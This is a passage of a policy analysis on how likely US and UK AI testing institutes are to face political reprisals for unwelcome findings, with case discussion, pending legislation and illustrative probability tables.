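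If the institute published its finding about Grok, officials would probably attack the testers' neutrality. Lutnick has already complained about "censorship", and a test that depends on the tester's judgement would be easy to describe that way. Officials would probably remove the people responsible and tell the institute to leave the subject alone. Cutting the budget would be slower and would also hurt the security testing that other officials want.

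A finding that American models have a Republican slant would be very risky for the US institute to publish, but the institute is unlikely to produce one. Its staff can see the danger, and no one has asked them to test for such a slant. The UK institute is even less likely to do so, because bias has been outside its remit since February 2025.

### Findings about the government's own AI

Governments also run AI systems themselves. On the morning of the accord, Trump unveiled America.gov, which Basu describes as an AI-powered front door to federal services. In a hypothetical test, the institute might find that America.gov wrongly told one in 20 disabled veterans that they did not qualify for a benefit.

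When a commercial chatbot fails, an official can present himself as the public's defender by demanding that the company fix it, but he can't do this with America.gov because officials chose the system, decided that it was ready, and attached the president's name to it. They may also have received warnings. People who lost benefits could sue the government, and Congress could ask who had approved the launch. The supplier might share the blame, but it would have good reason to point out that officials had accepted the product.

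These problems are worse with military systems, because mistakes can kill people and secrecy makes the mistakes easy to hide. The most important recent case is a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

### The strike on Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir that uses AI to process intelligence. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that one strike killed about 120 children at a school. Press accounts citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

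Palantir has replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault in the strike, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reported that Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

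| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| A strike on the school killed about 120 children | Newsweek reports it as fact |
| Maven helped select or process targets on a very large scale | Well reported |
| Outdated intelligence contributed to the strike | Officials have told reporters so; the Pentagon has not confirmed it in a published finding |
| Over-reliance on AI contributed | Some officials blame it; Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
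| Claude played a part in this strike | Not established |
| An AI system chose the school without human approval | Not established, and contrary to Amodei's account of how the system is used |

Several of these claims could be true together. If an old database listed the building as a military site, the software could have processed the entry correctly and still helped to kill the children. The speed of the campaign may matter as much as the software. If 2% of the entries behind 1,000 targets were out of date, there would be 20 wrong targets in a day. Reviewers with an hour for each target might catch 19 of them, while reviewers with two minutes might catch five. The software would be equally accurate in both cases, and the difference would come from how many reviewers commanders had assigned and how fast they wanted to go.

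A finding about such a system would therefore threaten officials directly. A tester who asked what went wrong at Minab would soon have to ask who set the pace and who ignored the warnings. The answers could end careers and might support accusations of unlawful killing. They would also weaken the administration's case for using AI freely in war, which it was defending against Anthropic in the same month. The two intelligence officials who lost their jobs in 2025 had undermined a deportation policy, and a finding about Minab would be at least as damaging.

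### Whether the institutes test such systems

Neither institute is known to have tested Maven, America.gov or any comparable government system. Khanna's letter describes the US institute's mission as evaluating commercial AI systems. The institute may well have tested the Claude models inside Maven, but this would reveal little about Minab, because a test of the model on its own can't show whether the Pentagon's target list was current or whether a reviewer had time to look at a photograph. If the UK institute has assessed systems that British ministries use, it has not published the results.

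In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests of weapons, including those that use AI, from 94 people to about 45, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Pentagon is gutting the team that tests AI and weapons systems* (O'Donnell, 2025). Hegseth said the cut would remove duplication and save money. It is not known to have followed any particular test result, so it is weak evidence of retaliation. But it came nine months before the war and left fewer people to assess whether a system like Maven was ready for it.

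The institutes are protected for now because they have little involvement with the AI systems that government uses. They could lose that protection as they work more closely with the officials who use AI. If the White House asked the US institute to check a system before an agency adopted it, the institute would have to either approve a system it doubted or put its doubts in writing. After a disaster, a written warning might be more dangerous to the institute than any other document, because it would prove that officials had known about the problem.

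## How publication, legal status and allies change the risk

The danger a test result poses to a testing institute depends partly on who hears about it and when. Suppose the UK institute finds that a new model will help plan an attack on a power grid. If the institute tells the developer three weeks before launch, the developer will probably fix the weakness and mention it near the end of a long system card. If the institute publishes the finding a month after launch, just before the developer goes public, the developer may lose investors, and ministers who praised the company will face awkward questions.

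### Private or public

A private report is less provocative, because the company has time to fix the problem and no official has to answer questions about it. But it is also easy to suppress, because an official has to persuade only the few people who have read it to keep quiet, and outsiders may never learn that it existed.

Publishing a result makes more enemies but removes one motive for reprisal, because officials can no longer suppress the result. They may still retaliate out of anger or to deter the next report, as they seem to have done after the release of the Venezuela assessment in 2025. The risk may therefore be highest in the weeks when officials know that an unwelcome report is coming and can still stop it.

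Publishing results on a fixed timetable would reduce the risk. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. If an institute used the same timetable for every model, a company could hardly call publication a hostile act, and outsiders would notice a missing report. The US institute can't commit to a timetable while it needs an exception to the publication halt for every report.

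### Named or unnamed

Naming a company gives it a grievance and a reason to seek help from its allies in government. Leaving the name out avoids this, but customers can't use the result and journalists will try to guess which company it was. An anonymous result also makes the whole industry look bad. That is probably less risky for the institute when the finding is about jailbreaks than when it is about broken promises under the White House Accord.

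Naming many companies in one report may be safer than naming one, as the calm reaction to NIST's face recognition study suggests.

### Alone or with a foreign partner

A joint report is harder to suppress because a second government has a copy. If the White House had blocked the July report on Kimi K3, the UK institute could still have published its own results. Congress could also quote the report during the halt. Representative Ro Khanna cited its finding about Kimi K3's weak safeguards in his August letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, and asked how the Commerce Department would prevent similar problems with future Chinese models.

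But two governments have to agree on a joint report, so either can delay or weaken it. A British co-author also can't protect an American director from being fired, and critics could accuse the director of helping foreigners embarrass an American company. The Kimi K3 report doesn't show how likely such reprisals are, because the model was Chinese.

The UK institute would gain more from an American partner, since the White House could hardly punish it for a conclusion that the US institute had also signed. But the US institute would be least likely to get permission to sign the reports most likely to provoke American reprisals against the UK institute.

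### Before or after a model's release

Before release, a company can fix a flaw without apologising to customers. The main harm to the company is delay, which can still be serious when competitors launch new models every few weeks. The institute is also vulnerable at this stage, because so few people have the model that nobody else can confirm the result, and the company knows who found the flaw.

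After a model is released, other researchers can repeat the test, so the institute doesn't have to defend its result alone. However, a flaw found at this stage may now embarrass the government too. If officials already tested the model under the June 2026 executive order, people will ask why they missed the flaw.

### Elections and share offerings

Officials have more reason to delay a bad result shortly before an election, because their opponents would use it. They also have more reason not to fire anyone, because a dismissal would create a second news story. An institute that publishes a report in the last weeks of a campaign may therefore be fairly safe until the vote and at greater risk afterwards. The evidence for this is thin. The UK institute's May 2024 report on weak safeguards came weeks before a general election and brought no known reprisal. The US publication halt lasted through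 the November 2026 midterms, but nobody has reported that officials had the elections in mind.

The argument about share offerings is more convincing. A company about to sell shares could lose billions of dollars over a result that would normally bring a week of bad press. US securities rules also limit what it can say publicly around that time, so it may prefer to complain to politicians privately. But its lawyers would probably tell it to disclose the finding and leave the institute alone, because pressuring a government tester would be a serious legal risk if investors later learned that the company had hidden a known problem.

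### What the bills would change

Several proposals in Congress would write the US institute into law, but none had been enacted by early December 2026. Any that don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

The most generous proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would authorise $100 million a year for the institute from 2027 to 2029. Transformer reported in July that the draft had almost no chance of passing in this Congress, because most Democrats thought it would override too many state AI laws. Its sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that one part became the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits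 and transparency reports from frontier developers.

Another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), has got further. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) reports that Obernolte's bill was introduced on 18 June and cleared the House science committee a week later. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the vote was unanimous. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the current appropriation. Obernolte called this sum "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million.

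Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced a bill in February that would also make the institute permanent. MeriTalk noted that an earlier version cleared a committee in 2024. Members of both parties have supported the idea for at least two years, but it has not become law.

The two House texts would protect the institute against some reprisals much better than others.

| Reprisal | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft |
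|---|---|---|
| Cut the budget | Little protection: Congress must still vote the money | Better protection: the director could also charge fees and spend them without a new vote |
| Remove the head | None | None |
| Control publication | Some: the director may publish evaluations | Some: the institute must publish summaries of audit findings |
| Change the mission | Good: the law would require tests of American and Chinese models | Good, for the same reason |
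| Move it to another office | Good against a formal move out of NIST; none against informal reporting | Good against a formal move out of the Commerce Department; none against informal reporting |
| Cut off access to models | None: testing agreements stay voluntary | Some: the institute would receive auditors' reports, but not guaranteed access to models |

The biggest gap is the director's lack of job protection. In both texts the Commerce Secretary appoints the director, and neither limits the reasons for a dismissal. If the AI Security and Innovation Act had been law in 2026, the White House could still have forced out Collin Burns. The publication halt would have been harder to defend, because the law would have let the director decide whether to publish. But a director who can be fired at any time may not want to use that right.

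Congress may struggle to fill this gap. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. One of them, *Slaughter*, arose from President Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

Both texts would also bar the institute from publishing information a developer had given it unless the developer agreed. Test results may not count as such information, but a company could argue that they reveal something about a model it shared in confidence. But neither text would let federal or state governments regulate a company using information it had supplied, so companies would have less to fear from the institute's tests and less reason to attack it.

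The AI Security and Innovation Act would make it harder to hide a finding that Chinese models had caught up with American ones. Every year the Commerce Secretary would have to send two congressional committees a comparison of American AI systems with those of foreign adversaries. Lutnick could still choose the wording, but he could not avoid the subject. The draft Great American AI Act would have the institute's director send a similar report to Congress, which would be better protection against a secretary who disliked the findings.

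The institute's legal status would also expire after five years under the AI Security and Innovation Act and after three under the draft. An opponent who could not get Congress to abolish the institute might only have to stop Congress from renewing the law.

### Moving the institute out of NIST

The Great American AI Act draft would put the institute in the Commerce Department without placing it inside NIST. The AI Security and Innovation Act would keep it in NIST but would let the Commerce Secretary study whether to move it elsewhere in the department.

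A move within Commerce would give the institute more standing and one fewer layer of management, but would not protect it from the Commerce Secretary, who would still appoint its director. A move to the Energy Department, which some lawmakers have discussed, would remove the conflict with Commerce's duty to promote growth. Energy also has experience with national security work and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, according to Transformer, but its secretary serves the same president.

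The institute could also lose some protection by leaving NIST. NIST has a long-standing scientific reputation and thousands of employees, and protests by its staff and other scientists helped save Allen Astin's job in 1953. A small new office would have fewer people to protest on its behalf.

### Closer to the White House

The UK institute has a larger budget than the US institute and a link to the prime minister, which gives some support to the hope that closer ties to the White House will bring the US institute attention and money. But the British government gave the UK institute much more money from the start, so its closeness to the prime minister may be a result of its importance rather than the cause. The US institute had seen no obvious benefit by early November, when ABC News reported that its allocation was still $10 million.

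The critics' worry that officials could alter or mute findings is plausible, but no altered report has come to light. Alteration is harder to detect than suppression, because the public still gets a report and has no earlier version to compare it with. An official could replace "the safeguards failed" with "the safeguards need further work" without changing any numbers. The developer has usually seen the original result, as has the UK institute if the work was joint, so either could notice a change. But a developer would have little reason to complain about a softer version.

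The White House has also given one man more power since October, when it planned to have three of the institute's senior officials report partly to Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. In November, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, reported that Jay Clayton, already the director of national intelligence and head of the Super Intelligence Force, would temporarily take over Cairncross's office. If the October plan still stands, Clayton, who coordinates the government's AI policy, will also help supervise people who might find fault with it.

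This could end some of the rivalry that seems to have hurt the institute in the summer. It also leaves fewer senior officials who might defend a finding that Clayton disliked. The arrangement is meant to be temporary. The nominee for cyber director, Kirsten Davies, needs Senate approval, and senators could ask her during confirmation whether she would let the institute publish again.

### What its allies achieved

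On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios asking them to allow the institute's research to be published "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that open results help other researchers, and that the institute's tests of DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. His office made the appeal public four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

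Three weeks after the letter, the institute published its report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Two more reports on Chinese models followed, but reports on American models did not resume. Budd had praised this kind of result, so his letter may have helped, but the president had already requested such reports in his AI Action Plan, and nobody involved has credited Budd.

Khanna, a Democrat, was more confrontational. In his August letter, he also asked Lutnick to justify the removal of two directors, the missing web page and the blocked reports, and accused the administration of creating an unstable environment at the institute. The accusation was fair but gave Lutnick little incentive to cooperate, and as a member of the minority party, Khanna could not force him to reply. In November the institute still had no permanent director, and the halt was still in place.

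By August, OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. This is evidence that a company can want a stronger tester even though the tester examines its models. But OpenAI has its own reasons, since a credible federal institute makes it easier to argue that states don't need their own AI rules. A company that wants a well-funded institute also may not want it to publish embarrassing results. The institute's annual allocation did not change after OpenAI's appeal, although Congress had little time to change it.

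None of these allies visibly changed the institute's leadership or restored its freedom to publish about American models. The administration could ignore their appeals with almost no consequences. Astin's defenders were more effective because the government needed the staff who threatened to leave. The US institute's technical staff may have similar leverage if officials need them to test new models, but no such threat has become public.

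### An independent clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a way to make AI testing less dependent on one government office. In a memo published the day before Trump signed the White House Accord, it called for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to AI companies. Companies that chose to take part would fund the system through fees. Unlike under the accord, they could not pick a friendly auditor.

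Having several accredited private auditors do the testing would make some reprisals much harder. A minister can't fire a private auditor, and an angry company could not stop its fees from reaching an auditor that criticized it. If one auditor lost its accreditation after a damaging report, others could repeat the test.

But the fees are voluntary, so a company could leave the system after a bad result. If several large companies left together, the auditors might run out of money. The clearinghouse would also be a tempting target, because whoever controlled it could refuse to accredit a critical auditor or give it only unimportant work, and outsiders might never learn why. Politicians who wanted to cut the US institute's budget could also argue that private auditors had made the institute unnecessary.

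## Estimating the chance of reprisal for each kind of finding

A forecast with a number and a deadline is easier to check than a claim that one finding is riskier than another. But its terms must be exact, as people who bet on the US institute's future discovered.

Users of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, bet on whether the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) would survive under Trump. One question, *Will the US AISI cease to exist under trump?*, settled as yes soon after the institute was renamed in June 2025. A trader had argued that a new body had replaced the old one. Another question, *If Trump is elected, will the shutdown of the US AI Safety ...*, was about whether anyone would announce the institute's closure during 2025. It settled as no because the moderator thought the renamed body was the same organisation after a restructuring.

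The second question was originally whether Trump himself would shut the institute down. The final wording covers a shutdown by anyone, because "Trying to decide if it was Trump's doing could be contentious". A forecast about reprisals has to address the cause, so it must specify what evidence would be enough to establish it.

### A question that could be settled

The forecast question is whether at least one of four things happens to an institute within twelve months of an official outside it learning of a finding, with credible evidence that the finding was a reason:

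- The government dismisses the institute's head or forces a resignation.
- The government or a committee of the legislature formally proposes to cut its budget by at least a quarter.
- An official stops it from publishing the finding, or others like it.
- The government formally moves it to another office.

Credible evidence means an official document, sworn testimony, a public statement by someone who took part in the decision, or separate reports from two news organisations that each cite people with direct knowledge. The evidence may come out up to three years later, because internal documents often take that long to become public. An order to withhold only the details that would help an attacker doesn't count. While the US publication halt lasts, a refusal to release a particular report counts only if officials refused because of its result.

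None of the events of 2026 would resolve this question as yes. When Chris Fall resigned from the US institute, the Commerce Department gave CyberScoop no details. Khanna (2026) wrote that the White House had "abruptly ousted" him, but relied on press reports and did not mention a finding. The October plan that Reuters relayed would have moved three officials, not the whole institute. The publication halt comes closest, but nobody has identified a result that prompted it. The dismissal of Allen Astin over AD-X2 in 1953 would easily count.

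The four events do not include losing access to models, which companies and foreign governments can also cause. This loss matters mostly for the UK institute and needs its own estimate.

### Starting from few cases

If six findings have brought no reprisals, the obvious estimate of the risk is zero out of six, or 0%. Nobody should be that confident after six cases. A rule from the 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace avoids this by adding two imaginary cases, one with a reprisal and one without. For k reprisals in n comparable cases, the estimated chance of a reprisal next time is:

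(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Six findings without a reprisal therefore give an estimate of 1/8, or about 13%. With no cases at all, the rule gives 1/2, which reflects only a lack of data. The imaginary cases matter less as real ones accumulate, but the rule doesn't specify which real cases to count.

| Cases counted | Reprisals (k) | Cases (n) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight well-known government test results, from AD-X2 to the UK's 2024 tests | 3 | 8 | 40% |
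| Battery additives tested by the National Bureau of Standards | 1 | about 100 | 2% |
| Unwelcome results from the UK institute | 0 | 6 | 13% |
| Public reports by the US institute on failed safeguards in a named American model | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The three reprisals in the first row are AD-X2, the back-pain guideline and the Venezuela assessment. The road safety cuts of 2025 do not count as reprisals because they fail the test of cause, and the Aquella case does not count because the Bureau could still publish a summary. The six British results are two rounds of tests in 2024, a survey of the industry's safeguards, the jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and the report that open models were catching up. Counting every round of jailbreaking separately could easily give 20 cases and an estimate of 5%.

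The share of government agencies that a study finds have ended depends heavily on which agencies it counts. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) discusses a study by Herbert Kaufman that compared the US agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. Of 421 agencies, 27 had ended, or 6%. But Kaufman's method missed every agency created after 1923 and abolished before 1973. Lewis followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and 251 of them had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59%, although his paper prints 62%.

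For a typical AI finding, the 40% from famous cases is surely too high and the 2% from battery additives is probably too low. If we know only that a finding is unwelcome, roughly 5% to 10% seems a sensible starting estimate. The finding's content and whom it hurts can then change the estimate a lot.

### Multiplying the steps

A reprisal needs several things to happen in turn, and a forecaster can estimate each one separately. Suppose the US institute finds that a Chinese model is as capable as the best American ones. The inputs here are illustrative:

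1. Officials with power over the institute learn of the finding: 0.9.
2. If they learn of it, it harms them or an ally: 0.7. Lutnick has boasted of American dominance, but other officials might find the result useful.
3. If it harms them, they blame the institute: 0.5. They could blame smuggled chips or regulation instead.
4. If they blame the institute, nobody stops them from acting: 0.6.

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.189, or about 19%

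Each number is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. This condition matters most for the last step, because an official angry enough to blame the institute will also try harder to overcome objections.

The 19% estimate includes reprisals that outsiders never prove. If credible evidence emerged for 60% of reprisals, the forecast question would have only about an 11% chance of resolving as yes.

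This method can underestimate the chance of reprisal in two ways. Long chains tend to produce low answers because people rarely give any single step a chance close to 100%. Ten steps at 80% each give a combined chance of about 11%, even though each step looks likely. A single chain also describes only one way for a reprisal to happen. If the Commerce Department and the White House each had a separate 19% chance of punishing the institute, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.81 × 0.81, or about 34%. The two would influence each other, so the true figure would probably be between 19% and 34%.

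### Why a departure proves little

Estimating the chance of reprisal requires working out whether a finding caused a later setback. The setback is good evidence of a reprisal only if it would have been unlikely without one.

Suppose an institute's head leaves within a year 60% of the time when no finding has upset anyone, and 90% of the time when officials want to punish the institute for a finding. If the head leaves, the odds that officials wanted to punish the institute rise by a factor of 1.5 (90/60). An initial estimate of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) would therefore rise only to 14% (odds of 1 to 6).

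Suppose officials ban publication 5% of the time in an ordinary year and 30% of the time after a finding they want to punish. A ban then multiplies the odds that they want to punish the finding by 30/5, or 6, so someone who put the chance at 10% before the ban should raise it to 40%.

These figures are also illustrative, but 60% is not an unreasonable guess for the US institute. When Fall resigned, Straight Arrow News counted him as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year. Senior career managers in the US government leave much less often. Vanderbilt University (2017) reported the political scientist David Lewis's estimate that their yearly turnover rises from 8% to 8.6% under a new administration, and to 10.2% in agencies whose outlook clashes with the new president's. If such a manager had a 10% chance of leaving anyway and a 60% chance of leaving after a finding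 that officials wanted to punish, a departure would be as informative as the ban.

In early 2022 President Erdoğan of Turkey sacked Sait Erdal Dinçer, the head of the national statistics office, after it reported inflation of 36%. The Christian Science Monitor's *Latest front in data integrity* noted that he was the office's fourth chief in five years. That is three changes, or 0.6 a year, so the dismissal alone would have been weak evidence of reprisal. But Erdoğan also accused him of exaggerating the numbers, which is far stronger evidence of the motive.

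A proposed cut to a testing institute's budget can also be weak evidence of reprisal for its test results, because the institute's whole parent agency may be facing cuts. As a trader pointed out on Manifold, Trump's 2026 budget proposed $325 million less for NIST, the US institute's parent agency.

A publication ban is also weaker evidence of a reprisal when officials have other reasons to impose one. In June 2026 officials were worried about hackers and were competing over who should test AI models, so a ban was much more likely than in an ordinary year. If the chance of a ban without any offending result was 20% rather than 5%, the ban multiplies the odds that a reprisal took place by only 1.5, no more than a director's departure does.

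### The estimates

The ranges below are this reference's own judgement, and nobody has measured any of them. They give the chance that a reprisal happens, whether or not proof of it becomes public. Each assumes that the institute has finished a report, that officials know about the report, and that it is public or soon will be. The ranges for the United States also assume that the present administration is in office.

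| Finding by the US institute | Chance of reprisal | Likeliest form | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system the government uses has killed people or wrongly denied them benefits | 25–50% | Report withheld; dismissal if it gets out | Officials chose the system and could face legal trouble |
| A favoured company's chatbot leans Republican | 20–45% | Dismissal | It suggests that agencies are breaking the president's own order |
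| Most companies have broken the White House Accord | 15–35% | Report withheld | It discredits a policy Trump made personally |
| A disfavoured company's model is safe, while the government is acting against the company | 15–35% | Report withheld, or dismissal over ties to the company | It undermines the government's case |
| A Chinese model has caught up | 10–30% | Report delayed or withheld | Lutnick's boast, and the value of American AI companies |
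| A favoured company's model has a serious fault | 4–15% | Report withheld | Officials want the company to succeed, but can usually ignore the result |
| An American model has a dangerous capability | 1–5% | Wider limits on publication | Officials can use the result, but may overreact |
| All leading models have weak safeguards | 1–5% | Wider limits on publication | No company can complain of unfair treatment |
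| A disfavoured company's model has a serious fault | Under 2% | None likely | The result is useful to officials |

The first five ranges overlap so much that their order is partly a guess. The difference between those five and the last three is much more reliable, because it depends on whether a result contradicts something officials have said or done.

| Finding by the UK institute | Chance of reprisal | Likeliest form | Main reason |
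|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system the government uses has seriously harmed people | 8–25% | Report withheld | Ministers chose the system |
| A British AI company that ministers promote has failed badly | 5–15% | Report delayed | It contradicts a national boast |
| A widely used chatbot is politically biased | 3–12% | Report withheld | Bias is outside the institute's remit, which gives ministers an easy excuse |
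| American companies have broken their safety promises | 2–8% | Report withheld | Ministers have delayed a law |
| A leading American model is dangerous or has weak safeguards | 1–3% | Report delayed | The institute reports this regularly |
| Chinese models have caught up with American ones | Under 2% | None likely | British ministers have little pride at stake |

The British estimates are lower mainly because ministers have recently treated bad news about AI as useful. In its letter of 29 November, the institute warned that safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the prime minister wants the G-20 group of the largest economies to agree a compact on AI during Britain's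 presidency in 2027, which gives him a reason to welcome alarming results until then. A funding cut of a quarter also looks very unlikely so soon after the extra £120 million that Hürriyet Daily News reported.

We can't learn much from this about the first two rows, where the findings would embarrass Burnham himself, so we based those ranges mostly on how politicians behave in general.

The UK institute could also face reprisals from the US government. If it reported that American companies had broken their promises and that Britain therefore needed a law, the chance that the White House would respond by interrupting its access to new models might be 5% to 15%. September's interruption showed that the White House can do this, though it quickly reversed the decision.

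### How the ranges compare with other research

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of reprisals for AI test results. The closest research is about abolition, which is much harsher than any of the four outcomes in the forecast question. The 426 agencies in Lewis's data existed for a combined 6,550 years, and 251 of them ended, a rate of about 3.8% a year from all causes. A single finding is therefore unlikely to get an institute abolished, and the 25% to 50% at the top of the American table makes sense only because it covers milder penalties.

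Lewis did not count a change of name alone, or the transfer of a whole agency to a larger one, as an ending. He counted an agency that survived in some form as ended only if its name, location and functions had all changed. By that standard the US institute survived 2025, since it remained in NIST.

He also argues that agencies with small budgets and no statute are easier to abolish, which describes the US institute well. He found that the danger increases when an agency's political opponents take power. Greasley and Hanretty (2016) summarise the wider American research similarly, with an "unfriendly majority" as the main political risk.

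One of Lewis's examples comes close to a reprisal for research. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics' predictions of cotton prices had annoyed members of Congress, and its community survey in Mississippi, which dealt with race, had annoyed Southern conservatives. The conservative Farm Bureau Federation had also consistently opposed the agency. When Eisenhower became president, his agriculture secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, abolished the bureau and divided its functions between two other offices. The findings probably contributed, but the bureau had so many enemies that it might have been abolished anyway.

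*The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, studied British executive agencies, the semi-separate bodies that carry out much of a ministry's work, between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to abolish agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially ones with a lot of media attention. Meeting its targets made no difference to an agency's risk of abolition. The comparison is loose because the UK institute sits inside a ministry and is not an executive agency, but the findings are a reason not to assume that good work or fame will protect a testing body.

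Budget forecasts are a little closer to predicting reprisals. In Manifold's market *If Trump wins, will the US AI Safety Institute receive an increase* (2024), traders put the chance of an increase for fiscal year 2026 at 26%. Only an appropriation signed into law by the president would count, and the market's creator later confirmed that money for the renamed institute would count too. In November 2026 ABC News still gave the allocation as $10 million, the amount Congress set in 2024. The traders were right to doubt an increase, but a stagnant budget is not a reprisal, and only 14 people had bet.

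This research supports the pattern in the two tables, in which politics affects the chance of reprisal more than the quality of the work does. It can't confirm the individual numbers, because none of it counts dismissals or publication bans.

### Changing the weakest assumptions

In the example of the Chinese model, raising the first input, the chance that officials learn of the finding, from 0.8 to 1 only raises the result from 17% to 21%. The last two inputs are much less certain because they depend on what a few people would decide.

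| Chance that officials blame the institute | Chance that nobody stops them | Chance of reprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 19% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 45% |

Reasonable people could pick any of these rows, so the 10% to 30% range for this finding may well be too narrow. For example, a forecaster who thinks officials would simply blame smuggled chips should put the chance of a reprisal below 10%.

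The last input also depends on the form of reprisal. For a publication ban in the United States, 0.6 is probably too low, since even the Republican appeal that Senator Budd's office (2026) published in June did not bring back reports on American models. Raising the input to 0.8 gives an estimate of 25%. For a dismissal, 0.6 may be about right or even too high, since staff who threaten to leave can persuade an official to reconsider.

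### How a change of government reorders the list

The American ranking depends heavily on who is president. A new president from the other party would not be embarrassed by Trump's accord and might welcome proof that it had failed. The estimates below for that president's first year are rough and, again, this reference's own judgement.

| Finding by the US institute | Now | New president from the other party |
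|---|---|---|
| A government AI system failed under Trump | 25–50% | 3–10% |
| A chatbot from a company Trump favoured leans Republican | 20–45% | 1–5% |
| Most companies have broken the White House Accord | 15–35% | 1–5% |
| A Chinese model has caught up | 10–30% | 5–15% |
| A chatbot from a company the new president favours leans Democratic | – | 10–30% |
| An AI system the new government launched has seriously harmed people | – | 15–40% |

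The finding about China becomes less likely to bring reprisals at first, because a new president can blame the old one for losing the lead. That excuse would probably stop working within a year or two, and sooner if a new commerce secretary made a boast like Lutnick's. Findings about the government's own AI would again be the most likely to bring reprisals once the new administration had its own systems to defend.

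Even so, the institute would not be safer overall, because a new president would be more likely to rename it, move it or replace its head for reasons unrelated to its tests. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004) found that the risk of abolition for US agencies peaks about five years after their creation and is lower when different parties control the White House and Congress. The US institute will be five years old in November 2028, two months before the next president takes office.

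### The findings nobody publishes

People who fear reprisal avoid the results most likely to bring it. They can choose another subject, test fewer models or soften a conclusion. This protects them, but the public record then makes publishing such results look much safer than it is.

Suppose an institute could make 120 unwelcome findings. For 100 of them the chance of a reprisal is 2%, and for the other 20, which embarrass powerful officials, it is 40%. If the institute published everything, it could expect ten reprisals, or one for about 8% of its findings. But if its staff avoid 18 of the 20 embarrassing findings, it publishes 102 and can expect 2.8 reprisals, a rate of less than 3%. A researcher who looked only at the riskier kind would find two published examples. There is a 36% chance that neither brought a reprisal, in which case she might conclude that such findings were safe to publish.

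Laplace's rule gives a 13% chance of reprisal based on the UK institute's record of six unwelcome results without one, but that figure shouldn't be applied to the findings at the top of the British table. Most of the six results are about safeguards in American models, so British ministers had little reason to resent them, and none is about a system that ministers use.

Self-censorship is especially hard to prove when it happens at the planning stage, because there is no draft to leak. The fearful mood at the US institute doesn't show that anyone there has dropped a test. Better evidence would be a list of planned tests to compare with the finished ones, or former staff describing subjects they had decided to avoid.

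Self-censorship also affects which reprisal is likely to come first. The chance that a kind of finding leads to a reprisal in the next year is roughly the chance that the institute makes the finding times the chance of a reprisal if it does. The chances of making each finding used here are illustrative, and the chances of reprisal are the midpoints of the ranges in the American table.

| Finding by the US institute | Chance that it makes the finding within a year | Chance of reprisal if it does | Combined |
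|---|---|---|---|
| A government AI system has killed people or wrongly denied them benefits | 2% | 38% | Under 1% |
| Most companies have broken the accord | 10% | 25% | 2.5% |
| A Chinese model has caught up | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| An American model has a dangerous capability | Almost 100% | 3% | 3% |

The last row assumes only one such finding. If there were four in a year, each with an independent 3% risk, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%. The risks are not fully independent, because officials who tolerate one report will probably tolerate the next, so the combined chance is between 3% and 11%.

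A damning assessment of a military targeting system would therefore be the most dangerous report the US institute could write, but the next reprisal is more likely to follow a comparison with China or even a routine test of an American model.
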